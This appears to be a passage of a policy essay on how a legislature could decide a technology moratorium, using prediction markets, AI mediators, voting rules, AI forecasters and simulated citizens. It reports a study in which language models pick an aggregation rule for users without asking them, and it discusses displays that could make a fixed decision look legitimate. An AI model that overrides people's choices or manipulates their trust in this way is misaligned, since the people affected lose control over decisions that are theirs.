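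In 2003, the team presented the idea to a small audience. As Weijers recounts, one slide listed possible bets, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The next day, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a news conference at which Wyden called the scheme "grotesque" and Dorgan called it a "betting parlor". The government cancelled the scheme two days later without asking the team for an explanation.

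Weijers separates the factual claims in the senators' attack from the moral ones. A trial could have tested Dorgan's claims that the market would be nearly useless and would waste taxpayers' money, but not his moral objection that betting on death is offensive. Weijers cites an estimate from his earlier work that such a market would cost about as much as employing one more spy.

Weijers thinks policymakers should treat public disgust as a sign to look for moral reasons, since disgust alone can mislead. He adapts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Six hundred people are in danger. One plan will certainly save 200 of them, while another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Most people prefer the certain plan. But when they are told instead that 400 people will certainly die under that plan, most prefer the gamble,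 although the outcomes are the same.

This is good evidence that moral feelings can depend on wording, but it does not show that the senators' feelings did. Someone can understand exactly how a market on assassinations works, accept that it might save lives, and still object to the state inviting people to profit from a killing. That objection is a preference about methods, so making the market more accurate would not remove it. The team might still have fared better with different examples, since a market on harvests or refugee numbers could have provided some of the same information without naming a man who might be murdered.

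### What the law allows

American regulators now have to decide such cases regularly. The CFTC counted more than $25 billion in trading in 2025 on the prediction markets it regulates. Bloomberg's *War Bets Expand on Prediction Markets as DC Backlash Mounts* (2026) reported that Polymarket, one of the largest platforms, opened more than a dozen contracts on the conflict with Iran within a few days.

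Polymarket also offered a contract on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon, but withdrew it in March 2026 after protests on social media. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported that critics feared people with secret military information could profit. According to Catenaa's *Polymarket archives nuclear detonation betting contract after backlash* (2026), the platform had just advertised a 22% chance of a detonation by the end of the year. That price fits a probability of about 9% if a dollar would be worth three times as much to traders after a detonation, or 22% if a single distant detonation would not change what a dollar is worth to them.

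Federal law lets the CFTC block contracts on crimes, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and similar activities if it judges that trading them would be against the public interest, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule*. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC considered contracts on terrorism, assassination and war "highly likely" to fail that test. It argued that a payout could encourage violence and that anyone who learns of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading on it.

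The commission also doubted that the prices would be accurate, because governments keep the relevant facts secret and the law bars the people who know them from trading. The legislature has the same problem with hidden evidence, but in this case the law has good reasons to keep insiders out.

The commission approved a final rule on 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the rule does not automatically ban any contracts, but that the commission expects those settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail review in the overwhelming majority of cases. Each review lasts 90 days unless the platform agrees to an extension, and a contract may stay on the market if the review ends without an order. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. BTC-ECHO's *Wetten auf Krieg und Terror?* likewise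 reports that the commission will judge contracts individually.

A contract on the legislature's technology could easily fall under such a rule. The June proposal covered even neutrally worded contracts if an act of war, terrorism or assassination could trigger the payout. A bet on whether Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro would be out of office by a certain date would count as involving assassination, unless its terms limited the payout to causes such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death. By the same reasoning, a contract on whether the technology will kill a million people would count as involving terrorism, because terrorists might use it. The exchange could exclude deliberate attacks, but the price would then leave out misuse, which is half of what the legislature is worried about.

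Safeguards against profiting from death can change what a price means in other ways. HODL FM's *Polymarket archives nuclear detonation market* describes a contract on Kalshi, a regulated American platform, that asked whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader. If he left office solely because he died, the contract would settle at its last traded price instead of paying in full. Suppose traders had seen a 10% chance that he would be removed alive and a 20% chance that he would die. The fair price would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 cents, although the chance of his leaving office was 30%. Kalshi applied the clause after his death, which angered many traders. The price of a catastrophe contract with the same clause would not measure the risk of deaths.

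The legislature might do better with a contract on a published statistic. Under the June proposal, a bet on whether the oil price will exceed $120 does not count as involving war, even though wars move the oil price. A bet on an official index of national welfare seems closer to the oil bet than to a bet on an attack. The contract's price would still depend on what money was worth after a disaster, and the index might fall for many reasons besides the technology.

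Congress may soon leave the commission less discretion. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would ban contracts on death as well as on terrorism, assassination and war, and sent it to the House of Representatives, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). If the bill becomes law, limiting the legislature's contract to accidental deaths would probably no longer keep it from being banned.

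## AI systems that help people find common ground

Even with a perfectly accurate market, the legislature would still have to decide how to weigh a patient's cure against a neighbour's death. It could ask citizens. France, Canada and Iceland have made important national decisions using citizens' assemblies, in which a small random sample of the public discusses an issue. But assemblies are slow and expensive, and talkative members can get more than their share of attention. An AI mediator, which collects people's views and drafts statements for them to judge, might let far more people take part.

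### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator they built at Google DeepMind. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

The participants never talk to one another. Each deals privately with the machine, as the parties to a dispute sometimes do with a human mediator. If five citizens used it to discuss the moratorium, it would work like this:

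1. Each citizen spends about five minutes writing a paragraph that gives a position and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads the five paragraphs and drafts many candidate statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model uses each citizen's paragraph to predict how that citizen would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this to produce a shortlist, which the citizens rank themselves, and the same rule picks one statement.
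5. Each citizen privately criticizes that statement. The machine drafts revised versions in the same way, and the citizens rank those too.
6. The citizens say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidate statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other by a majority wins. If the majorities form a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method disregards the narrowest ones. Tessler and colleagues chose it because near-identical statements do not split the vote. Suppose three of the five citizens want a licence and two want a ban, and the model drafts three similar statements for a licence and one for a ban. If each citizen voted for a single statement, the licence supporters might each choose a different one, and the ban would win with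 two votes. Under the Schulze method, every licence statement beats the ban by three to two.

The simulated election is the main difference between the Habermas Machine and a chatbot that only summarizes everyone's opinions. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, tests that removed parts of the system showed that the election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

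### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. Participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatize the health service.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority view. Speed was a clearer advantage, since the machine took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

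The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version about two-thirds of the time. This could have been because participants had put more work into the revision, so the researchers ran another experiment in which one version of the machine received the critiques and another did not. Groups ranked the statements higher when the machine had received the critiques.

The process also brought people's opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. On average, the score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to this happening in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous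 rose from 23% to 39%.

Agreement did not change when 372 people rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. But groups also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from the procedure rather than anything specific to AI.

To find out whether the machine ignored minorities, the researchers used software that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning, and measured where each group statement lay between the opinions for and against. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. It seems that the first statement leaned towards the majority, and the minority's critiques then moved the revised one towards the minority. But participants' own opinions moved more often towards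 the majority, which gained members in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority gained members in 20% to 26%.

The test closest to a public decision was an online assembly of 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, income and region. They discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. A shift like the one on asylum could turn a defeat for the moratorium into a narrow victory, so its cause matters. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of mind. This is reassuring, but a test of this size could miss a small bias.

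The assembly also left out the stage where experts normally give evidence, and the machine does not check facts. If all five citizens had read the same misleading article about the technology, they would probably endorse a statement that repeated the article's mistake.

### Predicted votes and bland statements

The machine's election counts predicted votes, so a wrong prediction has the same effect as a miscounted ballot. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the model may misread people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. Participants can correct some of these mistakes when they rank the shortlist, but they never see the candidates that the predicted votes eliminated. The essay suggests showing people the predictions so that they can correct them.

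Nobody has shown that the method works for large groups. According to the essay, seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It would also be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some the model had invented. The essay proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining the tables in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. People could check the statement at each level. But if one person at every table feared a particular kind of accident, each table might drop the point as an individual worry, even though 100 residents shared it.

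Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be a search for consensus, and that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Those relationships would matter for the moratorium, because a laboratory director and a neighbour who endorse the same paragraph without meeting may not trust each other to keep to it.

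Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it because it describes their differences fairly, which the researchers call "settled disagreement". This answers the criticism that the machine forces people to agree, but a legislature given a fair description of a disagreement still has to decide what to do.

### Letting several statements stand

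A single statement may be the wrong format for describing a disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposed using a language model to write several statements, which can contradict one another, and a rule to ensure that together they represent the public proportionally. In a pilot with hundreds of participants, the method produced five statements to represent American views on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

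The method needs a model that can predict how much a given person would like any statement, and can write the statement that most people in a given group would approve of. In a sequel, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) added a limit on the total length of the statements. If 100 citizens share a limit of 200 words, each citizen is entitled to two words, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters.

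The procedure first asks the model for the statement that the largest number of citizens would approve of at the highest level. If at least 20 citizens like a 40-word statement that much, the procedure adds it to the list and sets aside the 20 who like it most, because that statement now represents them. If too few do, the procedure tries longer statements and then accepts a lower level of approval. It continues until it reaches the word limit or no citizens remain.

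If the model's answers are perfect, this guarantees what the first paper calls balanced justified representation. If 20 citizens would all "strongly approve" of some 40-word statement, the list must represent at least one of them with a statement they approve of at least that strongly. The same is true for every other level of approval and for groups and statements of other sizes. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those that nobody has proposed.

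Balance requires giving each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. If nine of ten people think one thing and the tenth thinks the opposite, one short statement for each side would include everybody but wrongly suggest an even split. Balance would give the larger group nine-tenths of the space. If 60 of the 100 citizens want a licence, 20 want a ban and 20 want no new rules, the licence gets 120 of the 200 words and each of the others gets 40.

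Real models make mistakes, but Boehmer and colleagues proved that the guarantee weakens only gradually as the mistakes grow. In their tests on drug reviews and on comments from an online consultation about improving a city, the method beat four simpler ones on both satisfaction and proportionality.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) described this as the only method so far that could be proved to represent people. But it does this by not requiring anyone to compromise. Although the list would show a legislature how many citizens hold each view and how they would word it, more than a yes-or-no poll would reveal, the legislature would still have three incompatible proposals.

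### A guarantee for minorities in a single statement

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) tried to guarantee minorities some influence over a single statement. They point out that the Habermas Machine's treatment of minorities is an average over many discussions, and that in any one discussion its voting rule lets a slim majority overrule everyone else.

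Suppose the machine drafts 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults people who fear the technology. If 51 of 100 citizens slightly prefer the insulting statement, it beats every neutral statement by a majority and wins. The Schulze method's resistance to duplicates makes this worse, because the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one.

Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the citizens can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In general, a group with a share t of the citizens can block a statement if they all prefer a share of the alternatives greater than

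1 − t + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for error. The core consists of the statements that nobody can block. In the example, the 49 citizens who dislike the insult prefer 99% of the statements to it, which is well above the 51% they need. Even two of them could block it.

The rule favours compromise when applied to the moratorium. Suppose 51 citizens rank the options ban, license, allow, and the other 49 rank them allow, license, ban. The Schulze method chooses the ban. Under the rule, if each option counts for a third of the alternatives and ε is zero, the 49 can block the ban because they prefer two-thirds of the alternatives to it, and blocking requires only 51% for a group of their size. The 51 can block allowing the technology in the same way. Neither group can block licensing, so licensing wins.

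To find such a statement among practically endless possibilities, Chooi and colleagues have a model draft many statements. They then pick citizens at random, one at a time, and each strikes out the remaining statement they like least, until one is left. The number of drafts needed depends on how much error people will accept, not on population size. For a 95% chance of a result with ε at 10 percentage points, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts and almost as many vetoes. No citizen could read that many drafts, so in practice a model would have to predict most of the choices.

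Far fewer may be enough. In their experiments, GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with varied backgrounds and wrote 100 statements on each of six topics, including abortion and policing. Each voting rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated the smallest ε at which no group of the 100 voters could block the chosen statement, so lower is better. On abortion, the average was 0.1 percentage points for a veto rule, 1.1 for the Schulze method and 8.7 for a vote in which each voter names one favourite. That last method did worse than choosing a statement at random, which scored 6.1.

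These figures suggest that the Schulze method usually does little harm and that the veto rule mainly protects against rare bad cases. But all the voters were simulated, and they may not disagree in the same ways as real people. The researchers found the same order among the standard voting rules when they used real rankings, but those were not rankings of policy statements.

Language models also wrote fairly good compromises without any vote, unless the voters leaned to one side. When all the voters were conservatives, a model that saw only their 20 statements on abortion scored 23 points, worse than the 18 for a random choice. A model that saw descriptions of the voters instead of their statements scored 11, and the veto rule still scored 0.1. A chatbot's compromise may therefore suit the general public much better than a particular community.

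The main weakness of the veto rule is that its result depends on how often the model drafts each kind of statement. If the model proposes a ban 60% of the time, a licence 10% and permission 30%, the 49 citizens prefer only 40% of the drafts to the ban, so they can no longer block it. The 51 can now block the licence, because they prefer the 60% of drafts that propose a ban. Only the ban is then left unblocked, although nobody has changed their ranking. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the public must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable, and suggest drafting from the viewpoint of randomly selected citizens. That would help, but citizens who had never considered a licence might not suggest one.

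### Someone has to choose the rule

Changing the voting rule can change the decision even when the options stay the same. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method for combining rankings, and if people score the options instead, someone still has to choose a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a patient and someone who lives beside a laboratory rate the three options from 0 to 10.

| | Ban | License | Allow |
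|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Neighbour | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum of ratings | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Choosing the option with the highest total rating leads to allowing the technology. Choosing the option that makes the less satisfied person as satisfied as possible leads to a licence. Both rules are reasonable, and the ratings don't determine which to use.

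In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (August 2026), Du tested what language models do in this situation. Each case had two people and five options. The two rules gave different answers in the main cases, of which 600 used made-up ratings and 600 used real film ratings. Du presented these cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

When users did not say who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases, usually without asking which rule to use. When users said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost never picked an option. Instead, they explained which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use. When users left the choice to the model, it always picked an option.

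The models chose differently. With the made-up ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest sum 79% of the time, Qwen 81% and Claude 53%. With the film ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose it 58% of the time, Qwen 86% and Claude 41%. All three applied either rule perfectly when told to, so they were not simply miscalculating. Repeating an identical request changed the answer in 8% to 20% of cases. If the legislature asked a model for a fair compromise, the result could therefore depend on which company's model it used, and could change if it asked again.

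Du selected cases in which the rules conflict, so the audit does not show how often they conflict. Two people choosing a film is also very different from a nation choosing a policy. But the audit shows that a simple instruction is enough to make current models leave the choice to the people involved, and a legislature could easily give that instruction.

The legislature would then have to choose a rule, preferably before it knew which option each rule would favour. Adding up ratings rewards exaggeration. In the table, the neighbour could make the licence win by rating it 10 instead of 5. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives this incentive to exaggerate as a reason to use rankings, as the Habermas Machine does, although an earlier version of the machine experimented with strength of preference. Protecting the least satisfied person could let one very fearful or very hopeful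 citizen determine the outcome for millions.

### Whether a shared statement answers the question

Suppose the machine avoids all these problems and drafts a sentence for Ana, Ben and Carla: "No laboratory should go ahead until the risk is acceptably low." All three legislators could endorse it. But Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and would accept anything below about 1%, so she thinks the laboratories can go ahead now. Carla puts it at 5% but would accept up to 9%, so she agrees with Ana. Ben also puts it at 5% but would accept only 1%, so he thinks the sentence requires a ban. They would still disagree about whether to ban the work after endorsing the sentence, and if no restriction is in force, the laboratories can go ahead.

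A more precise draft that answers the question might read, "No laboratory should go ahead until an independent regulator puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%." Ben can accept this, and so can Ana, who expects the regulator to confirm her estimate. They disagree about the facts but share a standard, so they can agree on a test and accept its result. Carla has different values and would object, because she expects the test to block a technology that she thinks is worth the risk.

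A system that selects for the widest endorsement will therefore tend to pick the first sentence over the second. Organizers could guard against this by asking everyone who endorses a statement what it would permit a laboratory to do the next day. If their answers differ, they agree on the wording but not on a policy.

Opinion polls have a similar problem. All three legislators would say yes if a pollster asked whether the government should stop the technology until it is acceptably safe, but only Ben would say yes to a five-year ban. Support would be 100% or 33%, depending on the question. A poll figure for "slowing down" a technology therefore means little without the exact wording and the alternatives offered.

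Public deliberation can produce a precise answer when the organizers insist on one. In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair, for example to healthy older people. Several rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and the public led to a new formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it. This is encouraging because the formula had to settle how much each factor counts in life-and-death decisions. But as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes, the process took 20 years, four times as long as the proposed moratorium. The participants also agreed that somebody should receive the kidneys, while people discussing a dangerous technology may disagree about whether it should exist.

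### Whether the losing side accepts the result

If no precise statement satisfies everyone, the legislature will have to overrule somebody. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could increase it.

In the study, 181 Americans voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. About half first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half of all participants saw a display that placed other participants on a scale from opposition to support and let users hear recordings of those people's experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

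Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. The effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and the evidence for it was weaker. Support for the policies did not measurably change, so people seem to have become more accepting of a decision they still disliked.

The interview made people feel more heard but had little other effect. It also seems to have weakened the benefit of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and reacted more strongly to losing. If so, consulting people at length may not help them accept defeat. The people with most at stake in the moratorium would probably also be the most invested.

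Some participants wanted better reasons than a vote count. One objected that majority support is "not a reason" because it does not show whether the policy is good for business. A citizen who lost the vote on the moratorium could make the same complaint, and would have a stronger case if the majority had relied on a poor estimate of the risk.

The decisions in the experiment were also fictitious. The researchers chose which participants to display so that average support matched a planned result, which allowed them to study how people react to losing. So the display increased people's trust in an outcome that the researchers had fixed in advance. A government could use the same display to make an arbitrary decision look like the will of the people. Participants' trust is not evidence that the process was fair, so an independent body would need to check the votes and the selection of recordings.

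## AI systems that answer in people's place

AI mediators still have to ask people what they think, which takes time and money. An AI stand-in instead predicts what a person or a population would say and answers for them. A legislature in a hurry might give such a system any of three jobs: forecasting whether the technology will cause a catastrophe, predicting how citizens would vote on the moratorium today, or working out what citizens would want if they knew the facts and had thought them through. Success at one job is little evidence of success at another. Events eventually show whether a forecast was accurate, and a poll can check a predicted vote, but nobody can observe what people would have wanted if they had reflected.

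### Forecasting the facts

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans. In July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running contest that compares the two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model combine them. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. Its developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

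Metaculus also runs a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

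Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores on ForecastBench come from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The company has an obvious interest in disputing the claim, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable over time and plans a new round with humans.

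Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction platforms and shows entrants the current price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, matched those prices almost perfectly. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August no entrant had demonstrably beaten the price it received, though the superforecasters hadn't either. A system that mostly repeats market prices would be little use on the moratorium if the law had banned the market. In early results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on questions about data series, such as share prices, where there is no betting price to copy. Those questions suit AI systems because answering them often depends on looking up how a series has behaved before.

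None of these contests tests forecasts of rare catastrophes. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead, and even a contest full of catastrophe questions would hardly notice the errors that matter. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p, someone who forecasts q scores worse on average than someone who forecasts p by

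(p − q)².

Suppose Ben is right that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Ana's forecast of 0.1% would then score worse than his by (0.05 − 0.001)², or about 0.0024 points per question, on average. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, puts the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 at 0.02 points, about eight times as much. A system could therefore match the best humans on a leaderboard and still be wrong by a factor of fifty about the risk Ana and Ben disagree on.

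The legislature also can't assume that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no correlation with their beliefs about existential risks, so picking out the most accurate forecasters would not have shown which view of the long run to trust. That result concerns humans, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI systems' accuracy extends to vaguer, long-range questions.

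There is also some evidence that more capable models do worse on one relevant kind of problem, forecasting series that grow faster and faster and may suddenly turn, such as epidemics. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested about 30 models on such series. Each model gave a range of estimates, from a low one with a 10% chance of being above the outcome to a high one with a 90% chance. On US measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse sixteen to twenty weeks ahead. They had raised their high estimates to follow the growth, but most outbreaks levelled off well below those estimates. More capable models did better on series that grew in a straight line before dropping, so sudden drops alone do not explain the failure.

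In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the 1980s hyperinflation. The possibility that a currency reform might stop the rise appeared in its written reasoning, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Telling models what the numbers were about fixed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues also show that scoring the same forecasts as yes-or-no questions can hide the failure or even make the better models look better.

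These errors tend to overstate the danger. If small accidents with the technology were doubling every year, a capable model might forecast a disaster even though the growth was about to stop. The experiment does not cover catastrophes with no earlier trend.

AI forecasters have one advantage over markets that matters for the moratorium. They could make the 1,024 forecasts per policy that might be needed to separate a policy's effects from its circumstances, which is too many for a market. A superforecasters' report can cost more than $10,000, but the firm FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast, so 2,048 forecasts for two policies might cost several thousand dollars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that at least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute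 found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers now test AI systems with a strategy game, because the researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

### Predicting what people would say today

Researchers simulate a survey respondent by giving a language model a short profile that includes details such as age, sex, race and political party, and having it answer as that person might. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) called this "silicon sampling" and found that GPT-3 reproduced many patterns in American election surveys.

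A copy of a particular person needs more material. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer as that person. The copies chose the same answer as the participants on 69% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. The copies therefore matched the participants' answers 85% as often as the participants did themselves. For copies given only demographic details, the figure was 71%.

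This is probably the best evidence that copies can work, but copies did much worse in a larger set of tests. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng and colleagues (2025) built copies of Americans from their earlier answers to about 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the copies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the copy's averaged about 0.2, so the copies accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The copies' answers also varied less than real people's. The detailed personal data did not substantially improve predictions of the average answer, and the copies were more accurate for educated, well-off and politically moderate people.

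The difference may come from the questions, because the General Social Survey covers familiar subjects, many of which are likely to come up in a two-hour conversation about someone's life, whereas the 19 studies put people in new situations. A five-year moratorium on a technology that most citizens have never heard of seems closer to the situations in those studies, and some citizens will have no opinion to predict until somebody asks them.

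Even a very accurate stand-in can get the overall result wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 citizens support the moratorium, and the system misreads one in five supporters as an opponent but makes no other errors. It misreads 120 people and is right about the other 880, or 88%, which is well above what Park and colleagues' copies achieved. But it reports 480 supporters, or 48%, so the moratorium loses.

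| Errors among 1,000 citizens | Read correctly | Reported support |
|---|---|---|
| 120 supporters, no opponents | 88% | 48% |
| 72 supporters, 48 opponents | 88% | 57.6% |
| 120 supporters, 120 opponents | 76% | 60% |

The system in the last row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the first, but its total is exactly right because its mistakes cancel out. A legislature therefore learns very little from a developer's claim of 88% accuracy and needs to know how often the system misreads people on each side. Simulating a million citizens instead of a thousand would still give 48%, but with a deceptively small margin of error.

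If the legislature knew that the system missed a fifth of supporters, it could divide 48% by 0.8 to get the true figure of 60%. But it could only learn the error rate by asking real people. If it polled 500 citizens and compared their answers with the predictions, the sample would include about 300 supporters. That would be enough to place the error rate between roughly 15% and 25%, and true support between 57% and 64%. Counting the 500 answers would give a range of 56% to 64%, so the simulation would add almost no precision. The simulation could save money if the same error rate held across many questions, but nobody would know whether it did without more polls.

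Even a correct prediction of a citizen's view does not count as that citizen's vote. Mongin distinguishes preferences from decisions, and under that distinction citizens have not decided anything when their AI copies favour a ban. They may not know that anyone consulted the copies. The copies seem more useful for testing the wording of a question before people answer it than for replacing their answers.

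### Working out what people would want

Today's opinions may be a poor guide if they rest on mistakes about the technology. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed giving a superhuman AI the starting goal of acting on what people would want if their mistakes and limits were removed. He did not intend this as a method for legislatures, but it is the best-known account of how a machine might answer for people according to their considered wishes.

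Yudkowsky's simplest example has two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond chooses box A, wrongly guessing that it is there. In a sense, that person wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this their volition. An AI that knew where the diamond was could give them what they wanted by overriding their choice and handing them box B.

The full proposal does more than supply missing facts. It extrapolates what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Extra knowledge alone might settle Ana and Ben's dispute over the moratorium. Carla would agree with Ben only if the other changes altered what she valued, and nobody can say in advance whether they would.

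Yudkowsky expected some wishes to keep conflicting. He thought an individual's extrapolated wishes might be unsuitable to act on because they were too unpredictable ("spread"), contradicted one another ("muddle"), or were very hard to explain to the person as they are now ("distance"). The AI would act only where people's wishes agreed strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create, and he wanted plans that would steer humanity into a narrower range of futures to require more agreement.

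Where people's wishes conflict, then, the AI does not act. This suits choices where doing nothing is safe. But if laboratories are already free to proceed, an AI that finds no agreement on a ban leaves them free, and Ben might fairly ask why the technology did not need the same agreement. Yudkowsky's rule favours rejecting a proposal, so somebody must first decide whether the proposal is to ban the technology or to develop it.

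The result may also depend on the order in which people consider the arguments. Suppose the first argument an undecided citizen hears moves her 4 points on a scale from opposition to support, and the second moves her only 2 because she has begun to make up her mind. If she reads about a laboratory accident and then about patients awaiting a cure, she ends at +2 and supports the moratorium. If she reads about the patients first, she ends at −2 and opposes it. She has the same information either way, and neither order is obviously right. The philosopher David Sobel raised a similar objection in 1994 to theories that define a person's good as what they would want with full information, since experiencing one kind of life can change how a person experiences the next.

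Yudkowsky could treat her case as spread and have the AI ignore it, but if many hard questions are like this, the AI may have little left to act on. He also proposed that people's own wishes should govern how the extrapolation works. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because people also disagree about how to reflect, and an AI would need a way to work out which method they would choose. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), argues that there are many ways of idealizing a person, which can lead to different values, and that at some point the person has to choose among them without a further standard.

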